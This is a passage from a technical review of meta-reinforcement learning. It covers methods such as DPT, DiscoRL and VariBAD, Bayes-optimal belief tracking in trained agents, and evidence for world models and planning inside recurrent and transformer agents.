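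The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, does without learning histories. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built each training example from a set of past interactions D with one task, a state s, and the best action a* in that state. The interactions could come from random play, an expert or a learning algorithm. The transformer learned to predict the best action from the rest:

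$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} -\log M_\theta\big(a^{*} \mid s,\, D_j\big)\right]$$

Here M gives the predicted probabilities and D_j contains the first j interactions, so the transformer is trained with both small and large amounts of evidence. In a new task, the agent starts with an empty record, samples each action from the predicted probabilities, and adds the results to the record after every episode. In a bandit, an episode is a single pull.

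The agent explores even though it was never trained to. When evidence is limited, several actions could be the best one, so an accurate prediction spreads probability over them. If the record makes the left lever 80 per cent likely to be better, the agent still pulls the right one 20 per cent of the time. Thompson sampling has the same effect, and Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to a general form of it under certain conditions. DPT explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms on bandits with five arms. In other bandits, where a hidden linear rule connected the arms' payouts, DPT learned to exploit the rule even when its training records came from an algorithm that ignored it.

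But an agent of this kind tries only actions that might be the best. In the eleven-arm task of Wang and colleagues, a perfectly trained DPT would never pull the informative arm, because that arm never gives the highest reward. Their recurrent network did pull it, because its outer loop maximised total reward over the whole lifetime.

DPT also requires someone to know the best action. A bandit's designer knows it from setting the payouts, but in most environments someone has to solve every training task first. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (Kulak, 2026) shows how much work this takes on a large scale. Its model, LDM-v0, draws on DPT and learned from about 3,000 environments by imitating roughly 4,000 specialist agents. Producing the data took 12 weeks on four servers, while training the main model took six days on two. LDM-v0 matched the specialists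 in about 1,000 environments, ranging from robot control to stock trading. It had trained on those environments, so the result shows how many tasks one network can learn, and Kulak leaves open whether it can adapt to new ones.

### Learning the update rule

The methods so far either use a learning rule that people designed or encode one in a fixed network. A more ambitious approach lets the outer loop discover a rule that can train other agents. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examined whether such a search could replace even basic ideas like stored values and prediction errors. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a much larger attempt.

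Their system, DiscoRL, gives each agent two kinds of output. One is its policy. The other is a set of predictions, some of which have no meaning assigned in advance. A second network, the *meta-network*, takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent should reduce. The agent then changes its own weights to reduce that loss. In simplified form, with θ for the agent's weights and η for those of the meta-network, the two loops are

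$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta_k), \qquad \max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_K)\big]$$

where J is the agent's expected return after K updates. MAML learns the starting weights and keeps the loss fixed. DiscoRL learns the loss, so the rule can train an agent that starts from random weights.

The meta-network also starts with random weights, so its first updates are useless. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, uses it to learn. The outer loop measures their performance and estimates how changing the meta-network would improve it. Over many rounds, the meta-network becomes an effective learning rule.

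Oh and colleagues discovered the first version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports a score of 13.86 on those games, averaged over the middle half of the results, which is higher than the scores of earlier hand-designed rules. Results on other environments are more informative, because these games were also used to discover the rule. The researchers tested Disco57 without further changes on two collections not used to discover it, the games of ProcGen and the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, they report results that were competitive with the best existing methods or better. The rule also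 worked for agents with far larger networks than those used to discover it, and it improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

The predictions without an assigned meaning carried information about the near future. Some predicted large rewards, and others predicted the upcoming entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over the available actions.

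Discovery takes a lot of computation, since hundreds of agents learn in parallel and an outer loop has to trace the meta-network's effect through their updates. The rule also doesn't make agents adapt quickly. Each new agent still needs a long training run, which is why *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* distinguishes the work from meta-reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Beck and colleagues count both as meta-reinforcement learning, but treat learning a task in a handful of episodes and finding general-purpose algorithms as different problems.

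### Speed, unfamiliar tasks and places to look for a model

| Method | Learned slowly | Changes in a new task | When behaviour can first change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | weights of a recurrent network | hidden state | at the next step |
| MAML | starting weights | weights | after a batch of episodes |
| Algorithm Distillation | weights of a transformer | context | at the next step |
| DPT | weights of a transformer | context | after one episode |
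| DiscoRL | update rule | weights | after one update, though mastery takes a full training run |

Beck and colleagues expect methods that adapt faster to be less general. DiscoRL fits this pattern, since it is the slowest of these methods to master a task and has been shown to work on the widest range of tasks. MAML fits it less well. Hoppmann and Scholz cite a test with a simulated cheetah, on tasks outside the training distribution, in which RL² scored around −150 almost from the start and MAML never did better than −400 (scores nearer to zero are better). One might have expected MAML to cope better with unfamiliar tasks, because gradient descent can go on improving an agent in any task. On some robot manipulation tasks, by contrast, MAML succeeded almost every time. Any ranking is provisional, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*,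 complained of a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms.

The methods also differ in where a researcher could look for an internal model. RL² is the most convenient because everything it remembers about the task has to pass through one hidden state of fixed size, which a researcher can follow as evidence comes in. The MAML agents in the running tasks had no memory from one time step to the next. They stored what they learned about a task in their weights, just as the single weight in the example above becomes 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the task. A researcher can compare the weights before and after an update, but nothing in the agent tracks the evidence during an episode.

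A transformer doesn't need to maintain a running summary of the task, although its activations at each step may still contain one. In DiscoRL, the agent's predictions are the obvious place to start looking for an internal model, and researchers have already found some structure in them that nobody designed. VariBAD, a descendant of RL², makes an internal model easier to find because its recurrent network has to output a probability distribution that represents its uncertainty about the current task.

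## How adaptive agents keep track of what they believe about a task

An agent in a new task has to remember something of its experience, but it rarely needs all of it. Suppose an arm of a bandit pays with a fixed probability that the agent does not know, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Twenty pulls can produce more than a million different sequences of results. The order of the results says nothing about the arm, however, so the agent needs only the number of payouts, which has 21 possible values. If the arm has paid h times in n pulls, the probability that it pays on the next pull is

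$$P(\text{payout}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

A summary of this kind is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that matters for future predictions or decisions. The full list of 20 results is also sufficient, but it includes their order, which is irrelevant here. The count is a *minimal* sufficient statistic because it differs between two histories only when they lead to different predictions.

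The belief state introduced earlier can now have an exact form. It is a probability distribution over the tasks M that the agent might be in, given the history h_t so far, and Bayes' rule updates it after every step:

$$b_t(M) = p(M \mid h_t), \qquad b_{t+1}(M) \propto b_t(M)\, p(r_{t+1}, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, M)$$

The agent multiplies the probability of each task by how likely the latest result was under that task, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For the single arm, the agent needs to store only the number of payouts and the number of failures, because these determine the whole distribution.

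### When information is worth a pull

A *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* makes the belief part of the state. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, define its states as pairs

$$s_t^{+} = (s_t, b_t)$$

of the ordinary state and the current belief. The probability of each next state, and the reward to expect, are averages over the possible tasks, weighted by the belief. The belief itself then changes by Bayes' rule. The rules of the task are still unknown, but the agent always knows which pair it is in, so the ordinary theory of Markov decision processes applies. The best policy for this enlarged process is the Bayes-optimal one. An action can be good because it brings reward, or because it leads to a belief from which the agent can make better choices.

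The smallest example has two arms and two pulls. One arm is known to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.52. The other has an unknown probability, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so its expected reward is 0.5. The agent should pull the known arm if it has only one pull left, but start with the unknown arm if it has two.

If the unknown arm pays, the formula above puts its chance of paying again at 2/3, and the agent should stay with it. If it does not pay, its chance falls to 1/3, and the agent should switch to the known arm. The expected totals are

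$$\text{unknown arm first:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0 + 0.52\right) \approx 1.093$$

$$\text{known arm first:}\quad 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04$$

Trying the unknown arm first lowers the expected reward of the first pull by 0.02 and raises that of the second by about 0.073. An agent that pulls the known arm first learns nothing from it, so it has no reason to change arms afterwards. Trying the unknown arm first is better as long as the known arm's probability of reward is below 5/9, or about 0.556. With one pull left, this threshold is 0.5.

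Thompson sampling, which ignores the time remaining, earns about 1.041 here, almost the same as an agent that never explores. It tries the unknown arm first only 48 per cent of the time, and afterwards it sometimes picks the arm that looks worse.

Working backwards from the last pull of a two-armed bandit is easy with two pulls, but 20 pulls allow about a trillion possible sequences of choices and results. Counting payouts instead of listing sequences makes the longer problem manageable. Most tasks have no such shortcut, and Zintgraf and colleagues call the exact solution "hopelessly intractable" for most interesting problems.

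### Why training should produce Bayes-optimal behaviour

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that meta-training can find such policies without anyone carrying out the calculation. They started with prediction and then extended the argument to action.

1. In each lifetime, the training procedure draws a task from the distribution and generates experience from it. The network receives the experience but never the identity of the task.
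2. The experience therefore already follows Bayes' rule. Take all the training lifetimes in which an arm drawn uniformly paid on the first pull. Good arms are over-represented among them, and the second pull pays in two-thirds of them, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives.
3. Suppose training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The average penalty is lowest when the network's predictions match the frequencies in its training data. A network that reaches this minimum predicts as a Bayesian would, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.
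4. When the network acts for reward, the outer loop maximises expected return over the task distribution, and the agent can base its actions only on its own history. The Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the one with the highest expected return under those conditions. A network that reaches the maximum must therefore earn as much as that policy.

The last step is harder in practice because the agent's choices determine what data it gets. The outer loop has to alternate between improving the policy and using it to gather new experience. Ortega and colleagues describe the result as *amortised* inference, meaning that training does the heavy computation in advance, and the network's fixed weights then produce each update with little computation.

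If two histories call for different actions, an optimal network must represent them with different memory states. However, the objective does not require it to merge histories that call for the same action. As Ortega and colleagues point out, training runs from different initial weights can therefore produce different internal organisations. They also trained a small recurrent network to predict the tosses of biased coins. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like a grid of head and tail counts.

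### What the argument assumes

Ortega and colleagues call full optimisation "a very strong assumption", and the two-pull task illustrates why. Exploring raises the expected total by only 0.053, while the total in a single lifetime has a standard deviation of more than 0.7. If we only compared average totals, we would need about 1,500 lifetimes with each strategy before the difference reached two standard errors. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the RL² agents did worse than the Gittins index, so training had not reached a better strategy that was available.

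The network must also have enough memory to distinguish histories that call for different responses. If the order of observations doesn't matter, the number of distinct cases grows slowly with the length of a lifetime. In the worst case, every history calls for a different response and the number grows exponentially. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested agents with no recurrent memory that saw only a window of recent time steps. Short windows made performance dramatically worse. A window as long as the whole lifetime restored nearly all of the lost performance on some tasks, but on others the gains levelled off, so access to the information was evidently not always enough for a network to learn to use it.

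Finally, new tasks have to come from the training distribution, because that distribution determines the agent's initial belief. If an agent has learned the best policy for the two-pull task and someone then replaces every unknown arm with one that never pays, the agent will still try the unknown arm first. It will earn 0.52 on average, instead of the 1.04 it would earn by pulling the known arm twice.

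### Comparing trained networks with ideal agents

Mikulik and colleagues also tested the argument on fourteen tasks small enough to calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. Ten were prediction tasks, in which the network received a series of outcomes, such as tosses of a biased coin or measurements scattered around an unknown mean, and gave probabilities for the next one. The other four were two-armed bandits. In two of these, each arm either gave a reward or did not, and in the other two, rewards were drawn from a bell curve. Every lifetime lasted 20 steps. The agents were LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network with gates, and the researchers trained ten on each task.

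The researchers first compared the trained networks' behaviour with that of Bayes-optimal agents. In the prediction tasks, they measured how far the networks' probabilities diverged from the optimal ones. In the bandit tasks, they compared only the rewards, since different policies can be equally good. On both measures, the networks were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agents. Networks with different initial weights also converged on much the same behaviour during training.

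The second comparison was of what goes on inside. In computer science, one machine *simulates* another if every state of the second has a counterpart in the first, and the counterparts produce the same outputs and stay matched as new inputs arrive. Mikulik and colleagues adapted the idea to systems that can match only approximately:

1. They gave the network and the ideal agent the same inputs and recorded the states of both.
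2. They trained a separate network, a translator, to convert the hidden state into the state of the ideal agent, which for a bandit with fixed payout probabilities consists of the counts for each arm.
3. They measured the error of the translation, which they call *state dissimilarity*.
4. They let the ideal agent choose from the translated state and compared its output with what the network had done. The difference is the *output dissimilarity*.

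They then did the reverse, translating the ideal agent's state into a hidden state and running the trained network from there. If all four errors are small, the two systems are computationally equivalent.

Translation from the network to the ideal agent worked well, with low dissimilarity in both states and outputs. In the opposite direction, the outputs did not always match. The researchers suspect that the networks' memories were sufficient but not minimal. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the ideal agent the same counts but may leave the network in different hidden states, so the counts alone would not determine which state a translator should produce.

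In the bandit tasks, state dissimilarity was often no higher before training than after. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a *reservoir effect*, in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to give each history its own hidden state. The translator can then learn which hidden states go with which counts, so it does the counting that the network has not learned to do. Low state dissimilarity therefore shows only that a translator could recover the belief from the hidden state, which may also be true of an untrained network.

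Training did change the outputs, but one of the two output comparisons adds little. If a translator can recover the belief and the network already behaves like the ideal agent, the ideal agent's choice from the translated state must match the network's. Translating in the opposite direction is a harder test, because the trained network has to act on a hidden state rebuilt from the ideal agent's state alone. That test gave mixed results, and the failures are hard to interpret because the rebuilt states may never have occurred in training. The translator supplied values only for the main directions in which hidden states vary, and the researchers set the rest to their averages.

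There is therefore strong evidence that the networks behave Bayes-optimally on these small tasks, and it also shows that their memory holds the information the tasks require. The networks "implement" Bayes-optimal agents only in a looser sense, because their hidden states hold information beyond the belief about the task, and decoding that belief from them does not show that training organised the memory around it.

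### Training a network to state its belief

Zintgraf and colleagues built the belief directly into VariBAD, a descendant of RL². Its recurrent network, the *encoder*, reads the history of states, actions and rewards, and at each step outputs a probability distribution over m, a short list of numbers that represents the task. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers mean. The policy is an ordinary network without memory. It receives the current state and the distribution, which can be given as a mean and a standard deviation for each number.

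A third network, the *decoder*, gives the numbers their meaning. During training it takes a sample of m and tries to predict the states and rewards of the whole lifetime, including steps that still lie ahead of the agent. The encoder and decoder learn together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid h_t)}\big[\log p(\text{lifetime} \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m \mid h_{t-1})\big)$$

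where q is the encoder's distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the previous one, so the belief changes only when the change improves prediction enough to justify it. Because the decoder has to predict rewards the agent has not yet seen, the encoder cannot succeed by merely storing the past.

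Zintgraf and colleagues demonstrated the method on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent gained 1 point for each step on the goal, lost 0.1 for each step elsewhere, and went back to the start after 15 steps. The decoder's predictions showed where the agent believed the goal might be. As the agent searched, the predicted chance of a reward fell to zero in the squares it had visited and stayed positive in the others. When the agent found the goal, the standard deviations of its belief shrank almost to zero.

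VariBAD also explored systematically. From the second episode on, a Bayes-optimal agent on a grid of this kind performs as well as an agent that knows the goal, and VariBAD did so from the third. An agent that guessed a possible goal, walked straight to it and then guessed again took six episodes to reach that level. This method, the equivalent of Thompson sampling for tasks with more than one state, wastes steps by crossing the same squares repeatedly.

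On simulated running robots, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. RL² earned less reward on one of the tasks, and its training was slower and less stable. These tasks are easier tests of belief than they look, because in two of the four, the robot only had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards, so a single probability describes all its uncertainty.

The agent uses the decoder only during training. Afterward, it acts on its belief about the task without simulating what will happen next. Zintgraf and colleagues also found that they could usually train the encoder on prediction alone, without a signal from the policy's rewards. Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this separation because policy updates are noisy and could tie the belief to the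 policy's current behavior. Their model also infers the task from states and rewards without seeing the actions. This is plausible for a robot arm, because successive states reveal much of what the arm did, but it would fail in a bandit, where the agent could not tell which lever had produced the reward.

### Whether prediction gives a cleaner belief

VariBAD's decoder shows that its belief can be read, but Zintgraf and colleagues did not run the two-way simulation test on it. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) ran that test on RL² and on an agent much like VariBAD. Predictive coding is the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next inputs and learns from the errors.

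Both agents had a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a *bottleneck*, a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units through which all information passed to the policy. In RL², reward trained all the layers. In the predictive agent, reward trained only the policy. The recurrent layer and the bottleneck learned only to predict the next observation and reward, with a penalty like VariBAD's on changes in belief.

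The researchers used six kinds of task with known Bayes-optimal solutions. These included the two-armed bandit, bandits whose reward probabilities changed during a lifetime, and a cart that had to work out which end of a track was its goal. In the *Tiger* task, the agent faces two doors. One hides a treasure worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that makes the agent lose 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen, which gives the tiger's side correctly 70 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on the version. Opening a door gains points on average only if the agent is more than 91 per cent sure that it is safe. To be that sure, the agent must have heard at least two more reports for one side than for the other at 80 per cent accuracy, or three more at 70 per cent. The belief state is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. In a harder version, the tiger has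 a 10 per cent chance of changing sides at each step, so old reports become unreliable.

Both agents came close to the best possible return on most tasks. The test of their internal states separated them more clearly. These are the state dissimilarities that Kuo and colleagues report for two of the tasks, multiplied by 100:

| Task and direction | RL², recurrent layer | Predictive agent, recurrent layer | RL², bottleneck | Predictive agent, bottleneck |
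|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit, network to belief | 1.19 | 0.71 | 5.41 | 1.77 |
| Two-armed bandit, belief to network | 11.43 | 21.37 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Oracle bandit, network to belief | 0.51 | 0.14 | 6.45 | 0.08 |
| Oracle bandit, belief to network | 53.72 | 39.33 | 51.29 | 2.33 |

A translator could recover the belief from the recurrent layers of both RL² and the predictive agent with little error. It could not reconstruct either recurrent layer from the belief, because these layers also held other details of the history. On the two-armed bandit, this reconstruction was worse for the predictive agent than for RL². Only the predictive agent's bottleneck matched the belief well in both directions. A narrow layer was not enough by itself, since RL² had one of the same size that did not match as well.

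The predictive agent did not have the advantage on every measure, since in two of the changing bandits the belief was easier to recover from the bottleneck of RL². The penalty on changes in belief also seems to matter. When Kuo and colleagues removed it, the match worsened on most tasks. Using reward to help train the encoder brought no consistent improvement.

### How far the two studies disagree

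Both studies tested recurrent networks on the two-armed bandit with fixed probabilities, and their findings largely agree. The networks earned close to the Bayes-optimal return, and a translator could recover the belief from their hidden states. In both studies, recovering the hidden states from the belief was harder. Mikulik and colleagues had already proposed that the networks stored more information than necessary, and the later results support this explanation. The studies differ mainly in emphasis, with the earlier one stressing that the belief is present and the later one that it is mixed with other information.

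The two studies' numbers are not comparable. Kuo and colleagues used simpler recurrent networks and lifetimes of 40 pulls on this task. They took their test sequences from the Bayes-optimal agent, while Mikulik and colleagues took theirs from the trained network. Mikulik and colleagues also reduced each hidden state to the same number of dimensions as the ideal agent's state and rescaled the result. This kept between 88 and 97 per cent of the variation in the trained networks, but it may have discarded some of the extra detail that counted against the recurrent layers in the 2025 study. Kuo and colleagues describe no such step. Without rescaling, the size of the error also depends on how strongly a layer's units vary, so comparisons between a recurrent layer and a bottleneck need some caution.

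The more serious difference is in behaviour. The *oracle bandit* resembles the eleven-arm task of Wang and colleagues, in which one low-paying arm reveals which of the others pays best. RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use what it revealed, whereas the predictive agent learned the best policy. Wang's network had solved its version of the task, though according to Kuo and colleagues it received the clue in a more structured form. RL² also fell short on the hardest Tiger task, which has a moving tiger and 70 per cent accuracy. These results show that ordinary meta-training can miss the optimum on tasks with only ten or eleven possible arms, or with two doors. They do not refute the argument of Ortega and colleagues, which applies only to networks that reach the optimum.

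Kuo and colleagues suggest that RL² failed on these tasks because it had not learned an adequate representation of its history. They also moved agents trained on the moving tiger at 70 per cent accuracy to a version with 80 per cent, where the predictive agent scored −15.9 on average and RL² −25.6. But RL² had already done worse in training, so its lower score in the new version doesn't show how much a better representation of beliefs helps. Prediction also gives the encoder something to learn from at every step, whereas reward gives little information about which earlier observation was useful. This additional training signal could have improved the belief and the policy separately. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need agents that learned equally good policies but differed in how compactly they stored their beliefs.

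## World models and planning found inside trained agents

An agent's belief about the task is its estimate of which rules apply. A world model predicts what a particular action would lead to under those rules. An agent plans only if it uses these predictions to choose its actions. In the racing game, a planning agent might compare where the car would end up if it braked now or a second later. Another agent might have learned through practice that braking early works better on slippery tracks. It would then act on its belief about the track without predicting anything.

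An agent can have a world model without using it to plan. VariBAD, for example, does not use its decoder's predictions when it acts. In a bandit, a belief and a world model are almost the same thing, because a belief about an arm's payout is also a prediction of the reward from pulling it.

### What would count as evidence

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. An agent that takes a new route as soon as the old one is blocked has used some information about the layout, but several mechanisms could produce the same choice.

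In decoding, researchers train a simple model, called a probe or decoder, to read some quantity from the network's activations, such as the agent's position or the state it will reach next. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the agent uses it. Even an untrained network can pass some decoding tests because of the reservoir effect described earlier.

Interventions test whether an agent uses its internal representations to make choices. Researchers change the network's activations, or block it from reading part of its memory, and check whether the agent's choices change as the hypothesis predicts. Claims that an agent plans need this kind of evidence most, because an agent plans only if its predictions about the future affect what it does.

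### The two-step task

Neuroscientists developed the *two-step task* to separate model-free from model-based choice by behaviour alone. Wang and colleagues gave a modified version to their recurrent network. Each round begins in the same start state, where the agent chooses left or right. The choice takes it to one of two rooms, X or Y:

| Choice | Probability of reaching X | Probability of reaching Y |
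|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The good room gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other room does so with probability 0.1. A lifetime lasts ten rounds. Which room is good varies at random between lifetimes, but the probabilities in the table never change. If X is the good room, going left has an expected reward of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going right has an expected reward of 0.3.

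A reward after a rare transition distinguishes model-based from simple model-free learning. Suppose the agent goes left, lands in the less likely room, Y, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner raises the value of going left because a reward followed. A model-based learner treats the reward as evidence that Y is good, and so favors going right, which leads to Y more often. If both rooms were equally likely to be good at the start, the probability that Y is good is now 0.9, so going right is worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 and going left only 0.34.

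The standard analysis measures how often an agent repeats its first choice after each kind of outcome. The two kinds of learner should lean in these directions:

| Last transition | Reward? | Simple model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | stay | stay |
| Rare | Yes | stay | switch |
| Common | No | switch | switch |
| Rare | No | switch | stay |

Wang and colleagues trained their network with a model-free policy gradient algorithm. After they froze the weights, its choices matched the model-based column. By the usual interpretation in neuroscience, model-free training had produced a model-based agent.

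### A rule that looks like planning

A short rule can produce the same pattern. The agent goes left if the last round ended with a reward in X or without one in Y, and otherwise goes right. If it goes left, ends up in Y, which is rare, and gets a reward, the rule makes it go right in the next round. A planner would do the same, but the rule never predicts where a left turn leads. The outer loop could build this rule into the weights because left usually leads to X in every lifetime.

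The rule improves if the agent keeps a running score. It adds 1 for each reward in X or each visit to Y that brings no reward, subtracts 1 for the opposite results, and goes left when the score is positive. The odds that X is the good room are 9 to the power of this score, so the score is a complete belief state. Both rooms are equally informative, so the agent gains nothing by exploring, and no planner could earn more than this rule does.

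Wang and colleagues, citing 2015 work by Thomas Akam and colleagues, note that a model-free system can produce the model-based pattern if its representation of the state is rich enough. They suspect that their own network works this way. This is plausible because an agent in the Bayes-adaptive process of the previous section can store a value for each action in each combination of state and belief. The network still had to learn to combine the room it reached with the reward it got there, which a simple model-free learner does not do. This is good evidence that the network holds a belief about the task, but only weak evidence that it has a world model.

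An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by changing where the actions lead. Suppose left now usually leads to Y, and the agent sees this happen several times without any rewards. An agent that plans with an up-to-date world model should reverse its choices, whereas an agent following the short rule would keep choosing left to reach X. For the test to be fair, training would have to include many arrangements of transitions, because a network trained on only one would have had no reason to learn that they could change. With two arrangements, the network could store a separate rule for each, but with thousands, a general procedure becomes the more efficient solution. Wang and colleagues point to earlier recurrent networks which, after training on random mazes, approximated *dynamic programming*, a method that works out values backwards from the goal. They expect varied training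 to produce methods in "a grey area between model-free and model-based RL".

A more direct test, which Wang and colleagues did not run, would examine and alter the network's activations. If the network plans, its activations before it moves should represent a prediction of the room it will reach, and changing that representation should change its choice.

### Adding episodic memory

Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, gave an RL² agent an *episodic memory*, a store of particular past experiences, so that it would not have to explore a task again when the task returned. Each task came with a cue, such as a ten-digit binary "barcode". At the end of a task, the system saved the network's memory state together with the cue. When a similar cue appeared, it retrieved the saved state and added it to the current one:

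$$c_t = i_t \circ c_{\text{in}} + f_t \circ c_{t-1} + r_t \circ c_{\text{ep}}$$

Here c_t is the new memory state, which combines c_in from the current input, the previous state c_{t−1} and the retrieved state c_ep. The gates i, f and r control how much of each gets through, and ∘ multiplies each gate value by the matching element of the state. Adding the retrieved state directly works because the network can already use it. Supplying it as an extra input instead reduced performance to chance.

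They tested the agent on a bandit with ten arms, one of which gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. Each barcode came back ten times, and the researchers regularly changed which barcode went with which arm during training so that the weights could not store the pairings. A harder version replaced each barcode with a handwritten character, drawn differently each time it appeared. With its weights frozen, the agent had lower regret each time a character returned, while an agent without the episodic memory did not improve. On a four-by-four grid with a hidden goal, the agent explored on its first visit and, in the sample runs shown, took a shortest path on its second.

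The last experiment combined this memory with the two-step task. The good room now had a 10 per cent chance of changing in each round. In the second half of each run of 100 rounds, the agent saw a cue from an earlier round before making its choice. If it reached the same room as in that earlier round, it always got the same reward. Suppose the cue came from a round in which the agent went left, landed in Y by a rare transition and got a reward. *Episodic model-free* control would repeat the left turn, whereas *episodic model-based* control would go right, because that usually leads to Y, where the reward is guaranteed.

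Ritter and colleagues fitted the agent's choices with a weighted mixture of four strategies. Two, one model-free and one model-based, relied on the latest round. The other two were episodic versions of these, which relied on the round recalled from the cue. In rounds without cues, the fit gave weight to both strategies based on the latest round. In rounds with cues, it also gave weight to the episodic model-based strategy, but not to the episodic model-free one. According to the same paper, people show the same mixture in this task.

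The result extends the earlier finding to memories of single events, but it is open to the same objection. As long as right usually leads to Y, the agent needs only a rule that turns "reward in Y" into "go right", whether the information comes from the last round or a distant one. The fitted weights describe the agent's choices without showing how it computed them. Ritter and colleagues also examined one internal quantity, the gate on retrieved memories. On average, the gate was slightly more open in cued rounds where the agent chose correctly (0.365) than in those where it chose wrongly (0.358). They consider the difference too small to explain how the network coordinates its memories.

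### A transformer in unfamiliar mazes

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, tested for planning inside a three-layer transformer trained to predict the best action, like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Its record of past interactions came from a random walk with some animal-like habits, so the network did not have to explore, only to work out where to go from that record.

The study used two kinds of maze, inspired by experiments with rodents. One was a five-by-five grid with a hidden reward. The other was a maze that branched from a single root, where the agent could stay, go back to the parent junction or take either of two branches. The full test maze had seven levels and 127 positions. In every new maze, each position had an unfamiliar code of ten numbers, so the network could not recognise any place from training.

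In the grids, the transformer came close to the highest possible return once the record included one encounter with the reward. Fang and Rajan compared it with two forms of Q-learning, a model-free method that stores the value of each action in each state. One used a table with an entry for each position, and the other used a neural network that had to learn from the codes. Both trained on the same record until their values settled, but did worse than the transformer. Fang and Rajan acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the transformer had learned from many similar mazes and the Q-learners started from nothing. The comparison is more useful for showing what that earlier training contributed.

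When the record contained only a roundabout path to the reward, the transformer took a shortcut in over 60 per cent of simulations, often through squares that did not appear in the record. Random choice did so in 2 per cent. All the training grids had the same layout, so the network could rely on it and only had to infer which code belonged to which square.

Another was the ability to reverse a move. Suppose the recorded walk finds the reward at R and then continues through P to Q. The record contains no move from Q back towards R. Q-learning spreads value backwards along recorded moves, so no value reaches Q. The table-based learner matched the transformer from positions that the walk had visited before finding the reward, but did worse from positions visited only afterwards. The transformer had learned that if taking a branch leads from P to Q, going to the parent leads from Q to P. This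 is a small piece of a world model, since it predicts the result of an untried action.

### How the transformer chose its actions

Fang and Rajan then looked for the computation behind these choices. They first tested whether the network stored values. In the grids, a decoder could read the value of the current square accurately, but it was even more accurate when they defined value by straight-line distance to the reward instead of by the number of permitted moves. The apparent value was therefore probably a by-product of encoding where things were. In the branching mazes, the decoder could read the value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through the rest of the maze.

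They next tested for planning along a path. They reasoned that a network that plans a route at the moment of decision must retrieve the places between the agent and the reward. They estimated how much each remembered move contributed to the choice, and found that moves near the agent and near the reward contributed a lot, while those in the middle contributed little or nothing. The network also still chose correctly when they stopped the part of it that represents the agent's current position from attending to memories of the places in between.

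In the grids, the evidence pointed to a kind of compass:

1. The network combines remembered moves to work out where each place lies on the grid. By the second layer, a decoder could recover the agent's position with an error of less than one square.
2. It compares the agent's position with the reward's position to get a direction. Blocking attention to memories near either place harmed the choices only in the second layer, where this comparison seems to happen.
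3. It takes the action that points in that direction.

In the branching mazes, knowing the direction of the reward would not help, and the network appeared to label memories instead. From most positions, the best action is to go back towards the root. The agent must choose a branch only at the six junctions on the path from the root to the reward. While processing the record, the network links moves backwards from the reward and marks the memories on this path. To choose an action, it looks for marked memories of its current position. If there are any, it reads the correct branch from them, and otherwise it goes to the parent.

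Interventions support this account. When Fang and Rajan allowed the last layer to attend only to memories that involved the current position, the network's choices were no worse. The choices also remained correct when the layer could use only memories on the critical path, even when those memories were of moves away from the reward. Performance fell when it could use only memories off the path. A memory therefore held both a record of a move and the result of a computation that the network could look up later.

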